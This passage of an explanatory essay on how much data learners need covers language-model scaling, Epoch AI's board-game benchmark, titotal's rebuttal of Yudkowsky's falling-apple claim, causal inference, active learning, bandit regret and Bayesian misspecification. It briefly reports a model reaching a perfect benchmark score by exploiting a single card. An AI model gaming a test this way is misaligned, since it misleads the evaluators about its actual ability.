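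Patel's argument relies on the formula far outside the range in which anyone has tested it. According to *Chinchilla Scaling* (2024), an attempt to replicate the fit, the original experiments used models with at most about 16 billion parameters, so a model with 5 trillion is already 300 times larger. *Predicting Large Model Test Losses with a Noisy Quadratic System* (2026) fits the formula to training runs that use little computing power and uses it to predict runs that use more, and the predictions get worse as the difference in computing power grows.

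The factor of 8.5 also applies only to models that divide their computing power in the best way. If too few parameters caused three quarters of a model's avoidable loss, unlimited parameters would reduce its need for data by a factor of 4^(1/0.28), or about 140. The network that steers a self-driving car has to fit on a computer inside the car, so a shortage of parameters could explain part of Patel's driving comparison, even though it explains little of the one about words.

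### Whether loss on text is the right measure

A reader of Patel's essay objected that people are much worse than language models at predicting the next word. The reader argued that equal loss is a poor way to compare the two, because people would need far more data to reach a model's loss, if they could reach it at all. The reader suggested comparing how well people and models learn a new language from material in front of them, and thought models might need less data than people.

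This objection also weakens Patel's comparison of 200 million words with trillions of tokens, because people and models don't end up knowing the same things. A frontier model can write in dozens of languages and answer a wider range of questions about law, chemistry and programming than any one person could. Some of its extra data goes into this wider knowledge. But a model might still be unable to acquire an ordinary person's abilities from an ordinary person's data.

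Another reader pointed out that a small reduction in loss can sometimes produce a large improvement in a particular skill. A much larger model might therefore become much better at learning new tasks, even if it needed only 8.5 times less data for the same loss. We can't determine from the Chinchilla formula whether this would happen.

Byrnes thinks it is coherent, but false, to describe the brain as an enormous language model that learns quickly because of its size. People keep learning throughout their lives and plan with a model of the world, and the small circuits of the cortex don't resemble the layers of a transformer.

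Byrnes also argues that the comparison should include imagined practice. The game-playing program AlphaZero trained on 40 million games against itself. Even if 100 real games could have taught it the rules, Byrnes would still count the 40 million, because people have to fit mental practice into their lifetimes too, and someone playing chess in their head isn't learning much from their surroundings. By this count, methods that replace real experience with simulated experience are useful to engineers but don't make a program learn like a person.

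### Learning a new skill after training

A trained language model has a rich prior for any new task, since it has already learned from trillions of tokens. Patel argues that it still learns new skills more slowly than an educated person. AI companies pay at least hundreds of experts to write examples and grading criteria for each skill, and the model may then attempt each practice task hundreds or thousands of times. A programmer needs far less teaching to learn another language. If Patel is right, a shortage of prior knowledge isn't the whole problem.

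Byrnes similarly argues that companies would surely have used a general learning program if one could learn to drive in 30 hours after the equivalent of 18 years of exploring virtual worlds, reading and watching videos. This would be far easier, he says, than what Waymo and Tesla have done. The other side can reply that the resulting network might be too large for a car's computer, but Byrnes doesn't think that is the only obstacle.

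Models can also learn from their prompt or their own notes, without any change to their parameters. A model can often use an unfamiliar notation after seeing one example. For a long time, it was less clear whether models could improve at a complicated task through practice.

The research organisation Epoch AI tests this with EBR-bench, in which a model repeatedly plays an obscure, mostly card-based board game called *Earthborne Rangers*. Epoch AI published the first results in July 2026 in *AI doesn't get better at this board game with practice*. The models had the rulebook, could keep notes, and were told that only their last few playthroughs would count. Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro scored no better after 10 or 30 playthroughs, and all stayed far below the 20 out of 21 objectives that an expert achieved.

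The models also experimented very little. Players build a deck of cards before each playthrough, and the choice of deck can double the highest possible score. Epoch AI divided decks into 32 types, and each model used a single type for at least half of its practice. A strategy guide added only 2 to 3.5 objectives, so at least part of the problem was that the models struggled to follow good advice. Epoch AI later wrote a more detailed guide with step-by-step instructions, which helped more.

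Newer models do learn from practice. Epoch AI's *Earthborne Rangers (EBR-bench)* reports that by October, Claude Opus 5.5 completed five more objectives in one setting with ten playthroughs than with two, and other frontier models gained two or three. Ou's *AI can now learn from practice almost as much as humans* identifies Gemini 4 Neon, Gemini 4 Carbon and Claude Fable 5.2 as the first models to improve substantially over ten playthroughs.

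The comparison with people is rough because only 13 people completed Epoch AI's experiment, and their gains may look too large. The baseline for each person was their first two playthroughs, which they knew wouldn't count. The baseline for a model was a separate run of two playthroughs in which it tried to score as high as possible from the start. So the real difference in learning may be even smaller than the scores suggest.

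A high score doesn't always come from broad learning. Epoch AI's *EBR-bench update* (2026) reported that GPT-6 Astra achieved a perfect score on more than half of its attempts by exploiting one powerful card. The best human player had used the same card. Epoch AI has since banned the card to measure how well models learn the rest of the game.

These results weaken Patel's argument about trained models. With enough background knowledge, a model can now get much better at a complicated game from ten playthroughs, without hundreds of experts to teach it. But the improvement is in its notes and current working, not its parameters, so a fresh copy without the notes would have to start again. The results also come from only one game, and Epoch AI thinks AI companies could probably improve their models' scores by training them on similar games.

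### Observations that could settle the dispute

A useful follow-up to the video game study could use the still harder version that Dubey and colleagues built, which also reversed gravity. If people needed millions of key presses when hardly any of their knowledge applied, as the learning program did in the smaller game, knowledge would explain most of their usual advantage. If they still needed only tens of thousands, they would probably also have a better way of learning. Researchers would have to pay people enough to finish, since those who give up are likely to be the slowest.

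Researchers could also use a familiar training method to train a model as large as the brain on roughly what one child sees, hears and does, then give it 30 hours of driving lessons. If the model learned to drive competently, childhood experience and a large network would be enough to explain why people need less data. If it didn't, the explanation could still be either an inherited prior or a better learning method. To find out which, researchers could add simple built-in ideas like EMPA's and see whether the same method then worked.

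A cheaper approach would be to count how many expert examples a model needs to learn a new skill as its general training improves, with the teaching method unchanged. A steep fall in that number would support the view that a better prior is what matters, while a number that stayed high would strengthen Patel's case for a different way of learning. The skill would have to be absent from the model's training data, since a model that had already seen it would only seem to learn it quickly.

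### Whether a shortage of data would stop AI progress

The answer affects forecasts of how fast AI could improve. Forethought's *Data bottlenecks won’t prevent an intelligence explosion* (2026) considers a future in which AI systems take over AI research and accelerate progress. It accepts that current methods need too much data to learn every job in the economy, but argues that these systems could first work inside a data centre to find a learning algorithm that needs no more data than a person does. If 1,000 people in each occupation then recorded their work for four months, the AI would have more than 300 years of experience in each one.

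Forethought expects two obstacles during the acceleration. Today's models understand transformers partly because people have written millions of articles and programs about them, but no such material will exist for techniques that AI has just invented. Companies also now improve their training data by drawing on human experts, which will stop working once models surpass those experts. AI can produce its own explanations and harder practice problems, but this takes effort. Forethought would be surprised if these obstacles made the acceleration take more than twice as long.

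Inefficient learners may be able to discover efficient learning, since people have often invented things that do what people can't, but some of Patel's readers thought it circular to rely on them for this. An inefficient learner can also make up for its inefficiency by running many experiments, although this could be expensive. Forethought takes human learning as proof that an efficient algorithm exists, but says it is unclear how much the data efficiency of language model training has improved so far.

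The plan also depends on whether an algorithm developed on virtual tasks would work on real ones. Forethought argues that learning algorithms transfer much better than trained networks. A network trained on chess can't play Go, but AlphaZero's learning method produced networks that mastered each game. The transformer was designed for text but also works for images and sound. Human learning abilities evolved long before string theory, yet they are good enough for it.

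The no-free-lunch theorems show that no algorithm can transfer to every possible problem, so these successes must depend on structure that the problems share. If people learn quickly mainly because they exploit such general structure, AI researchers could plausibly find a similar method using code and mathematics. If people rely more on inherited expectations about objects, bodies and other people, an AI would learn much less of what it needs from code and mathematics, and would have to learn the rest from recordings of real work.

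## When thinking cannot replace observation

Better methods and a better prior both reduce the data that a learner needs. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about rationality and the dangers of AI, made a famous claim about how little data a reasoner far better than any person could need. In the short story *That Alien Message* (2008), he claimed that a Bayesian superintelligence watching a webcam would come up with general relativity, Einstein's theory of gravity, as a hypothesis by the third frame of a falling apple, though it might rank the theory below Newton's. It might even guess the theory from a single frame if it saw a bent blade of grass.

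In the story, people in a world where the average IQ is 140 see the stars begin to flicker in a code, at one bit a second. After a month and a half, they have about 4.2 million bits, which seem to show a scene from another universe. They have ten years to think before the next picture arrives, and after a few pictures they understand much of that universe's physics. Yudkowsky's moral is that even Einstein came nowhere near using his sensory data efficiently.

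### Three frames of a falling apple

A computational physicist who writes as titotal replied in 2023 that the claim is wrong, or at least misleading. titotal accepts that the first few images would teach a superintelligence a lot. If the apple turns slightly between two frames, points near the middle of its image move further than points near the edge, which suggests a solid, three-dimensional object. A third frame can show that the apple is speeding up. But each further frame adds less, and frame 2,001 adds hardly anything.

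At 30 frames a second, three frames span a fifteenth of a second, in which an apple dropped from rest falls about 2.2 centimetres. That is enough to roughly measure its acceleration. But Newton's theory also implies that all masses attract each other, and that the attraction weakens with the square of the distance. The frames would have to show one of these effects to favour his theory over the simpler rule that everything accelerates downwards equally. titotal calculated the attraction between two 0.1-kilogram apples half a metre apart. A similar calculation gives the following sizes for the effects over three frames, if one pixel covers about a millimetre.

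| Effect | Size over three frames (nanometres) |
|---|---|
| Fall of the apple | 22,000,000 |
| Width of one pixel | 1,000,000 |
| Slower fall of an apple dropped from a metre higher | 7 |
| Difference between general relativity and Newton's theory | less than 0.02 |
| Movement of each apple towards the other | 0.00006 |

Even after ten seconds, each apple would have moved only 1.3 nanometres towards the other, which is about the width of a few atoms. (titotal's figure is about ten times smaller because titotal forgot to divide the force by the apple's mass.) To anyone who doesn't know about the Earth, a video of two apples falling side by side looks like evidence against Newton, because the apples don't seem to attract each other.

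If measurement errors were all random, enough footage could in principle reveal even the 7-nanometre effect, because the errors would average out. With each measurement off by about a millimetre, one bit of evidence would take about 30 billion drops. But some errors are not random. Air flowing around two apples might push them together, as titotal points out, and a gentle breeze pushes an apple about 7 billion times as hard as the other apple pulls it. To measure the attraction between masses in 1798, Henry Cavendish had to build special equipment, with balls of about 160 kilograms, a delicate balance and a shield against draughts.

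Other explanations fit the frames just as well. The camera could be on an accelerating spaceship, or the ground could pull on everything with a force unrelated to mass. Newton's explanation requires an unseen body about 10²⁵ times as heavy as the apple, with its centre millions of times further away than anything in view. titotal also tricked readers, who had tried to deduce general relativity from a picture of an apple and one of some grass. Both pictures came from computer graphics projects whose code contained neither Newton's theory nor Einstein's.

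### How many bits a law of physics needs

Defenders of Yudkowsky's claim reply that titotal imagines a clever human physicist, whereas a superintelligence might be closer to Solomonoff's learner, which favors short programs. They estimate that the equations of general relativity would fit in less than a kilobyte. A few images can contain megabytes of data, which seems far more than enough to pick out such a short theory.

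But most of those megabytes describe the apple's skin, the lighting and the background, which have nothing to do with gravity. titotal gives the example of a 400-megapixel camera in a dark room with its lens cap on, which provides no more useful information than a toy camera. In the story's closing discussion, Yudkowsky also grants that a bit conveys nothing about a quantity with which it is completely uncorrelated. The two sides therefore disagree about what a picture of an apple is correlated with.

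A program that explains the images also has to produce the pixels from the laws of physics, so it must specify a planet, a camera and an apple as well as a law of gravity. A program with cruder physics and a shorter description of the scene could easily be shorter overall. Defenders think the extra description might fit into about a megabyte, but nobody has worked it out, so the number of bits in the images doesn't settle the dispute.

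### Listing a theory and having evidence for it

Much of the disagreement disappears if we separate listing a theory, ranking it highly, and having evidence for it.

A reasoner with unlimited computation can easily list possible theories. Bernhard Riemann developed the geometry of curved spaces long before Einstein needed it, and Solomonoff's learner has every computable theory on its list before it sees the first frame. If Yudkowsky meant only that the right theory would be on the list, his claim is true of such a learner, but seeing the apple adds nothing. titotal reads the claim as a stronger one about how the learner ranks theories, because a monkey at a typewriter could also produce the right equations without deducing them.

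How theories rank depends on the prior as well as the data. Some defenders argue that general relativity is about as simple as Newton's theory to anyone familiar with curved geometry, since its main equation fits on one line. Others answer that the equation looks natural only to someone who already knows that the speed of light is constant. Watching the apple fall can't settle this argument, because both theories predict the same fall.

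Evidence is whatever changes the odds. The invented prior below shows how a theory can become much more probable without improving its odds against its closest rivals.

| Theory | Before the first frame | After the third |
|---|---|---|
| Apples hover or fall at a steady speed | 90% | 0% |
| Everything accelerates downwards equally | 9% | 90% |
| Newton's gravity | 0.9% | 9% |
| General relativity | 0.1% | 1% |

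The three frames make general relativity ten times as probable, because they rule out the theories in the top row. But Newton's theory is still nine times as probable as general relativity, and the plain rule is still ten times as probable as Newton's theory. Billions more frames of the same kind would hardly change these ratios.

### What Einstein had to go on

A person can't list every theory, so they need evidence even to think of the right one. In *Einstein's Arrogance*, Yudkowsky calculates that singling out one of 100 million equally likely hypotheses takes about 27 bits of evidence. A test that a false hypothesis passes one time in a million supplies about 20 bits, and would leave about 100 false candidates. Yudkowsky infers that Einstein must already have had a great deal of evidence when he first wrote down the right equations. That would explain why Einstein said he was sure of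 general relativity whatever the 1919 eclipse observations showed. But many theorists have been equally sure of theories that turned out to be false, and Einstein may have been partly lucky.

Zahavy (2026) concludes in *LLMs can't jump* that Einstein can't have found general relativity by looking for patterns in data, because so few observations contradicted Newton at the time. The only known anomaly was a small drift in Mercury's orbit, about 43 arcseconds a century (an arcsecond is 1/3,600 of a degree), which astronomers had tried to explain with an undiscovered planet, Vulcan. Astronomers measured the bending of starlight near the Sun only after Einstein had developed the theory.

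Data can be evidence for a new theory without contradicting the old one. Experiments had shown that an object's weight and its resistance to acceleration are proportional to within one part in a billion. Newton's theory allows this but doesn't explain it, whereas Einstein's theory requires it. If the two quantities could have differed by any amount up to 100%, a match this close would provide about 30 bits of evidence for Einstein's theory. This count is generous, since a Newtonian could adopt the match as one more law. But the evidence came from centuries of increasingly precise experiments, beginning with Newton's pendulums. A webcam video of two apples would show the match only to within about 5%, or about four bits by the same count.

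Better reasoning would still have helped Einstein. Zahavy recounts that in 1913 he and the mathematician Marcel Grossmann came very close to the final equations, then rejected them because they wrongly believed the equations didn't reduce to Newton's law for weak gravity. The mistake took two years to correct. An ideal learner would have avoided that delay but would still have needed the centuries of measurement.

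Zahavy also argues that language models cannot invent new principles of this kind. Shalyt, Regev and colleagues (2026) argue in *Can AI Follow In Einstein's Footsteps?* that the difficulty is instead in judging which ideas are worth years of work. Novel ideas are easy to produce, they say, and AI systems have already produced surprising ones in mathematics. They recommend a test that Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, has suggested, in which an AI model learns only what people knew by 1911 and then tries to find general relativity. Researchers have made a first attempt at this test. Success would show that the observations available in 1911 were enough for a good reasoner, but failure would be harder to interpret, since either the observations or the reasoning could have been insufficient.

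### Hypotheses that the data cannot separate

More thought can't help a reasoner choose between two hypotheses that give the data the same probability. A head multiplied the odds on the biased coin by 1.2 because it was 1.2 times as probable with that coin as with a fair one. Data that are equally probable under both hypotheses multiply the odds by 1, which leaves them unchanged. This holds even if the reasoner has unlimited time, and however much data there is, as long as both hypotheses give it the same probability.

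Suppose a coin lands heads 60% of the time when someone flips it by hand. In a flipping machine, it might do the same, or it might be fair. A million flips by hand would not change the odds between these two hypotheses, but 270 flips in the machine would usually show which is true. *Inference Speed is Not Unbounded*, an essay by a pseudonymous computer scientist, gives a simpler case. The author has three siblings, the first male and the second female, and even a superintelligence could not work out the sex of the third from that statement.

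The same thing happens in Yudkowsky's story. After years of work on the first picture, two theories survive. One treats the picture as a projection from a five-dimensional space, and the other treats it as a step in a simple computation on a grid. The most brilliant people in that world can't decide between them until the first 128 bits of the next picture arrive.

Thinking can still help in such a case. It can reveal that two hypotheses that seem to agree make different predictions about data already in hand, as Einstein's theory did about Mercury. It can also identify a new observation that would distinguish between them, the kind Descartes said he needed.

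### Cause and effect

The best-known hypotheses of this kind concern causes. If people who exercise more are also more cheerful, exercise might make them cheerful, or being cheerful might make them feel more like exercising. *Interventional Score Geometry for Causal Inference* (Eslami, 2026) uses two models to show how completely the same data can fit both directions.

Let X be how much someone exercises and Y how cheerful they are, both measured from the average. In the first model, X varies with a variance of 1, and

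Y = 0.8 × X + noise with a variance of 1

In the other model, Y varies by itself with a variance of 1.64, and

X = 0.488 × Y + noise with a variance of 0.610

All the quantities follow the bell-shaped normal distribution.

| | Exercise causes cheerfulness | Cheerfulness causes exercise |
|---|---|---|
| Variance of X | 1 | 1 |
| Variance of Y | 1.64 | 1.64 |
| Covariance of X and Y | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| Average Y among people who happen to have X = 2 | 1.6 | 1.6 |
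| Average Y if an experimenter sets X to 2 | 1.6 | 0 |

With normal distributions, the averages, variances and covariance determine the probability of every possible set of observations. The two models have the same values for all of these, so a survey of a billion people would leave the odds at 1 to 1. Knowing which model is true matters for cheering people up, but not for guessing how cheerful a person is from how much they exercise.

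If an experimenter makes people exercise whatever their mood, Y can no longer affect X. If exercise causes cheerfulness, each person for whom the experimenter sets X to 2 provides, on average, 1.2 bits of evidence that it does. If it doesn't, each provides nearly 2 bits of evidence against it. Ten such people would typically move the odds from even to at least 4,000 to 1 in favor of the correct hypothesis.

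*Distinguishing cause from effect using observational data* (Mooij, Peters and colleagues, 2014) describes assumptions that can sometimes replace the experiment. If the effect is a curved function of the cause plus noise, and the noise is unrelated to the cause, then describing the cause as a function of the effect will usually leave noise that depends on the effect. The direction in which the noise looks unrelated to the supposed cause is therefore probably the causal one. We can also identify the direction of a straight-line relationship if the noise isn't normally distributed. Eslami's example has straight lines and normal noise, so neither method works there.

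Mooij and colleagues tested such methods on 100 real pairs of quantities whose causal direction they thought they knew, such as the altitude and average temperature of weather stations. One of the best methods got 63% right, give or take 10 percentage points, compared with 50% for guessing. A person can tell immediately that altitude affects temperature, because they know that heating a station wouldn't change its altitude. That knowledge comes from earlier experience of moving and heating things.

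The test also assumed that one quantity in each pair caused the other, but often neither does. Countries with more storks have more human births, mainly because large countries have more of both. The way data are collected can also mislead. A mechanic who sees only cars that won't start will find that those with a good battery tend to have a broken starter motor, though neither part's condition affects the other's.

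Knowing how to design experiments greatly reduces the number needed. *On the Number of Experiments Sufficient and in the Worst Case Necessary* (Eberhardt, Glymour and Scheines, 2012) considers how many experiments it takes to find which of N quantities cause which others. Randomising one quantity at a time may take N − 1 experiments, while randomising many at once takes at most log₂ N + 1. For 1,024 quantities, that is 11 experiments instead of 1,023. The result assumes no hidden causes, selection effects or causal loops, and each experiment may need many subjects. In the worst case, all 11 experiments are necessary, however well they are designed.

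### Choosing what to observe

Choosing observations well can save just as much when the question isn't about causes. Suppose a chemist knows that a substance melts between 0 and 100 degrees, with every temperature equally likely, and wants to find the melting point to within one degree. Each test shows whether a sample melts at a given temperature.

If the test temperatures are random, the chemist needs on the order of 100 tests. After 100, the gap between the highest temperature at which a sample stayed solid and the lowest at which one melted averages about two degrees, and after 200, about one degree. But a chemist who can choose the temperatures will test 50 degrees first, then 25 or 75, and so on. Each test halves the gap, so seven tests reduce it to 100/128, or about 0.8 degrees.

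Someone who already knows that the melting point is 37 degrees can teach it with two examples, a sample that stayed solid at 36.5 degrees and one that melted at 37.5. *An Overview of Machine Teaching* (2018) compares the three situations and points out that two examples are enough however precise the estimate must be.

| Precision | Random tests, on average | Chosen tests | Examples from a teacher |
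|---|---|---|---|
| 1 degree | 200 | 7 | 2 |
| 0.01 degrees | 20,000 | 14 | 2 |
| 0.0001 degrees | 2,000,000 | 20 | 2 |

According to *Interactive Machine Learning* (2025), choosing tests instead of using random ones gives an exponential speedup. This speedup depends on reliable tests, since one wrong result would send the search into the wrong half of the remaining possibilities.

The answer to a yes-or-no question supplies at most one bit on average, but an unlikely answer can supply more. This is how the teacher's two examples can identify one degree out of 100, which takes about 6.6 bits. After learning that a sample stayed solid at 36.5 degrees, a learner would expect a sample to melt at 37.5 only 1.6% of the time, so this result alone supplies about six bits. The teacher can pick such a surprising example every time, but the chemist can't without knowing the melting point. *Machine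 Teaching for Bayesian Learners in the Exponential Family* (2013) requires the teacher to use examples, since otherwise the teacher could just state the answer. It also notes that someone who wanted to mislead a learner could use the same methods.

A reasoner with perfect knowledge of methods can therefore reduce the number of tests it needs from 200 to seven on its own. To get that number down to two, it needs help from someone who already knows the answer, and that person had to do the tests or learn the result from someone who did.

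The savings also depend on the problem. *Activized Learning* (2011) shows that about log₂ m + 1 chosen labels can locate a threshold as accurately as m random ones, but that intervals are harder. Suppose a reaction works only within a band one degree wide. Until the chemist finds one temperature at which it works, a failure at 50 degrees doesn't show whether to go up or down. Finding the band by testing at one-degree steps takes about 50 tests on average, and changing the order of the tests doesn't lower that average if every position is equally likely.

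Even a teacher who knows the correct rule can't always teach it quickly by example. In the 1990s, Sally Goldman and Michael Kearns defined the teaching dimension of a set of rules as the number of examples a teacher needs for the hardest rule in the set, if the learner may choose any rule that fits the examples. The 1,024 rules described earlier each answer "yes" to a single, different question, so a teacher can identify any of them by showing that one question. If the set also includes a rule that answers "no" to everything, the teacher has to show all 1,024 questions to teach it, because the rule that answers "yes" to an omitted question would still fit the examples.

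### The cost of trying things out

The chemist loses only time by testing the wrong temperature. But often, making an observation also means making a decision that matters. For example, a doctor who wants to know which of two treatments works better has to give some patients the worse one.

Suppose that an agent can choose between two options again and again. One pays $1 half the time, the other pays $1 60% of the time, and the agent doesn't know these rates. Each time it picks the worse option, it adds ten cents to its regret on average. Tze Leung Lai and Herbert Robbins proved in 1985 that regret has to keep growing. In the long run, after T choices,

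Regret ≥ (gap between the options / D) × ln T, approximately

D is the average evidence, measured with natural logarithms, that one try of the worse option gives against the possibility that it pays as well as the better one:

D = 0.5 × ln(0.5/0.6) + 0.5 × ln(0.5/0.4) ≈ 0.0204

The agent must try the worse option about 49 × ln T times. The gap between the options is 0.1, so each of these tries adds 0.1 to the expected regret, which must grow at least as fast as 4.9 × ln T.

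| Choices | Tries of the worse option | Regret | Share of the best possible income |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 338 | $34 | 5.6% |
| 1 million | 677 | $68 | 0.01% |
| 1 billion | 1,015 | $102 | 0.00002% |

These figures come from a formula for very large T, so the first row is only a rough guide. The agent can never stop checking, because an option that has paid badly so far may just have been unlucky. If it is the better one, abandoning it loses money on every later choice. To keep the probability of this mistake to about 1 in T, the agent needs roughly ln T units of evidence, and each try supplies 0.0204.

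The theorem applies to every method that does reasonably well whatever the rates are. An agent that always picks the 60% option has no regret here, but it would do badly if the rates were swapped. So knowledge of methods alone can't eliminate the logarithmic growth in regret.

Some knowledge of the world can keep an agent's regret below a fixed limit forever. In 2013, Sébastien Bubeck, Vianney Perchet and Philippe Rigollet proved that this is possible if the agent knows how much the best option pays and a minimum gap between it and the others, even if it doesn't know which option is best. Suppose an agent knows that one of two options pays out 60% of the time and the other 50%. It learns from every choice, since an option that turns out to pay 60% of the time must be the better one, and the agent doesn't have to go back to the other to check. By the same calculation as for the two coins,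 it can expect to pick the worse option about 50 times in total and lose about $5, even over a billion choices. They also proved that knowing only the gap isn't enough to keep regret bounded.

### Mistakes that cannot be undone

So far, every bad choice has cost the agent ten cents and left it free to choose again. Some actions, however, leave it with no further choices. An agent might face a lever that will either double its income permanently or destroy the agent. If nothing it has seen is evidence of which will happen, it can find out only by pulling the lever.

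Tor Lattimore and Marcus Hutter showed in 2011 that no deterministic agent can eventually act almost optimally in every computable environment, a standard they called strong asymptotic optimality. This is because an agent that stops exploring may miss a better option that becomes available later, while one that keeps exploring keeps giving up reward. They also defined a weaker standard, which only requires the agent's shortfall, averaged over time, to shrink to zero. Some agents can meet it, depending on how much weight they give to later rewards, by exploring less and less often without ever stopping.

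Michael Cohen, Elliot Catt and Hutter later proved that an agent guaranteed to become asymptotically optimal in any computable environment will, with probability 1, eventually be destroyed or incapacitated. The proof assumes, roughly, that the agent never reaches a position in the true environment so good that nothing better is possible. As long as something better might exist, the agent has to keep trying actions whose results it doesn't know, and if some of them are fatal, it will eventually try one.

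The theorem sets no date for this, and it could take a very long time. Suppose an agent explores on day t with probability 1/t, so it explores less and less often but never stops. If each exploration has a 10% chance of destroying the agent, it has an even chance of surviving for about 500 days. If the risk is 0.1%, it has an even chance of surviving for about 10³⁰⁰ days. An agent that explores at a constant rate is likely to be destroyed much sooner. With a 0.1% risk each time, it has a 37% chance of surviving 1,000 explorations and less than a 1 in 20,000 chance of surviving 10,000.

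Many theorems about learning agents avoid this problem by assuming that the agent can recover from any mistake. Cohen, Catt and Hutter think this assumption has misled researchers. Their agent, like the mentored one described earlier, leaves exploration to a mentor, and it defers more often when it expects to learn more from watching. They guarantee only that the agent will eventually do about as well as the mentor. It may therefore never pull a lever that the mentor avoids, even if that lever would double its income.

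## Possibilities nobody has thought of

In almost every example so far, the learner gave the truth some probability, even if it was only one in a trillion. Misspecification means that the truth is not in the hypothesis space at all. Sometimes the reasoner has left it out on purpose to keep the calculations simple. Sometimes it is an unknown unknown, a possibility the reasoner hasn't thought of. In either case, Bayes' rule can't give the truth any probability, because the rule only multiplies the probabilities it starts with, and zero multiplied by any number is zero.

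### A coin that isn't on the list

Suppose a coin lands heads 70% of the time, but the learner still considers only a fair coin and one that lands heads 60% of the time. In 100 typical flips, 70 are heads. With the same factors as before, 1.2 for each head and 0.8 for each tail, even odds become

1.2⁷⁰ × 0.8³⁰ ≈ 430 to 1

The learner is now almost certain of something false, and further flips will make it more certain.

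| Flips | Odds for 60% over 50%, if the true rate is 70% | The same odds, if the true rate is 60% |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 430 to 1 | 7.5 to 1 |
| 200 | 190,000 to 1 | 56 to 1 |
| 1,000 | 2 × 10²⁶ to 1 | 560 million to 1 |

The learner becomes confident in the 60% coin faster when that hypothesis is false than when it is true. The extra heads count heavily against the fair coin, and with only two hypotheses, evidence against one is evidence for the other. A high posterior probability shows only that a hypothesis has done better than the others the learner considered.

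Once the learner has settled on 60%, it loses about 0.03 bits per flip more than someone who knows the rate is 70%, and the total keeps growing. If the learner had given the 70% coin even a one-in-a-million prior probability, that hypothesis would have become as probable as the 60% coin after about 640 flips.

The learner could notice that something is wrong. If the rate were 60%, the chance of 700 or more heads in 1,000 flips would be less than one in 10 billion. Statisticians routinely compare their best hypothesis with the data in this way, and a reasoner with good methods would too. But the comparison only shows that the list is too short. Someone still has to think of the missing hypothesis, which is easy for a coin and can be very hard for a law of physics.

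### Settling on the closest hypothesis

Berk (1966), in *Limiting Behavior of Posterior Distributions when the Model is Incorrect*, showed that under certain conditions, nearly all the probability ends up on a set of hypotheses that depends on the list, the prior and the true source of the data. The set contains only the truth if the truth is on the list. Otherwise it may contain several hypotheses, and their probabilities need not converge.

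The hypotheses in this set are the ones closest to the truth, as Kleijn and van der Vaart (2006) prove for a wide class of problems in *Misspecification in Infinite-Dimensional Bayesian Statistics*. Distance here is Kullback–Leibler divergence, the average extra log loss from using a hypothesis in place of the truth. The 60% hypothesis is 0.03 bits per flip from the 70% coin and the fair-coin hypothesis is 0.12, so the learner settles on 60%.

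In an example from Grünwald and van Ommen's *Inconsistency of Bayesian Inference for Misspecified Linear Models* (2014), a learner's probabilities can fail to settle. The learner considers only two hypotheses, that a coin lands heads 20% of the time or 80% of the time, but the coin is fair. Each head multiplies the odds on the 80% hypothesis by four, and each tail divides them by four. After 10,000 flips, there may easily be 100 more heads than tails, or the reverse, which puts the odds at about 10⁶⁰ to 1 for one of two equally wrong hypotheses. If the flips continue for long enough, heads and tails will draw level again and again, so the learner will keep switching between near-certainty in one hypothesis and in the other.

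### Doing worse than the best hypothesis available

A Bayesian learner predicts about as well as the best hypothesis on its list when measured by log loss, as Haussler and Barron's limit shows. Grünwald and van Ommen found that it can do much worse than that hypothesis by other measures.

In their main experiment, the learner had to predict a quantity from up to 50 measurements, only four of which mattered. It assumed the random noise had the same variance in every case. In fact, about half the cases had no noise, and in those the quantity and all the measurements were exactly zero. The noise in the other half had twice the average variance. The noise-free cases look harmless because they lie exactly on the line the learner is supposed to find.

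When the noise really was equal, the learner did very well. With unequal noise, it favored increasingly complicated models as the data came in, although the simple model with four measurements was the best on the list and had a reasonable prior probability. Over the first 100 cases, its average squared error was about three times that of the best model, and it overestimated the accuracy of its predictions. It eventually recovered, but this took much longer with 100 possible measurements than with 50. Grünwald and van Ommen suspect that with an unlimited number it would never recover. Grünwald and John Langford had earlier proved that this can happen in a more artificial problem.

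The trouble arises because a Bayesian learner predicts with a weighted mixture of its hypotheses, and the mixture can behave unlike any of them. Here, a mixture of complicated models that agree on the noise-free cases and disagree elsewhere can match noise that is present in some cases and absent in others, which gives it a low log loss. But a low log loss guarantees a low squared error only for a single model on the list, not for a mixture.

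Grünwald and van Ommen's remedy is to learn more slowly by raising the likelihood to a power η, the learning rate, before multiplying it by the prior. With η = 1, this is ordinary Bayes' rule, and with η = 0, the data have no effect on the learner's beliefs. For the coin, a rate of 0.4 would reduce the odds from 430 to 1 to about 11 to 1.

For each candidate rate, the method goes through the data in order and predicts each case from the ones before it. It calculates the loss expected from picking one hypothesis at random according to the current probabilities, rather than averaging the hypotheses. It then chooses the rate with the smallest total loss. This penalizes rates that leave the probability spread over hypotheses that disagree. The repaired learner did almost as well as the ordinary one when the assumption about noise was right, and far better when it was wrong.

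The experiment shows what can happen but doesn't measure how often. Grünwald and van Ommen describe their data as "evilly chosen" and say that real data need further study. A reasoner with complete knowledge of methods would also know their repair, but it only helps the learner find the best hypothesis on a list that still lacks the true one.

### Whether a list could contain everything

A learner could avoid the problem with the 70% coin by spreading its prior over all rates of heads, as Laplace's learner does. But that prior still leaves out most possibilities, such as a coin that alternates between heads and tails forever. Laplace's learner would keep giving heads a probability of about 50%, however long the pattern lasted.

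In 1963, the philosopher Hilary Putnam proved that no computer could use a list of all computable patterns (those a computer could produce) to learn every one of them. He was criticising Rudolf Carnap's attempt to define how strongly any evidence supports any hypothesis. Putnam argued that an adequate method should eventually detect every computable pattern and should itself be computable, since otherwise nobody could follow it, but no method can meet both requirements.

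The proof takes any computable predictor and builds a sequence that defeats it:

1. Calculate the probability that the predictor gives to heads on the first flip.
2. If this is more than 50%, make the first result tails. Otherwise, make it heads.
3. Show the predictor this result and calculate its probability of heads on the next flip.
4. Choose the opposite again in the same way, and continue forever.

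We can apply the procedure to Laplace's learner, which assigns heads a probability of (h + 1)/(n + 2) after h heads in n flips.

| Flip | Learner's probability of heads | Result | Probability it gave to this result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1/2 | Heads | 1/2 |
| 2 | 2/3 | Tails | 1/3 |
| 3 | 1/2 | Heads | 1/2 |
| 4 | 3/5 | Tails | 2/5 |
| 5 | 1/2 | Heads | 1/2 |
| 6 | 4/7 | Tails | 3/7 |

The result is the alternating sequence, which a child would soon recognise. The learner never assigns the actual outcome a probability above 50%, so it loses at least one bit per flip, while someone who knows the pattern loses nothing.

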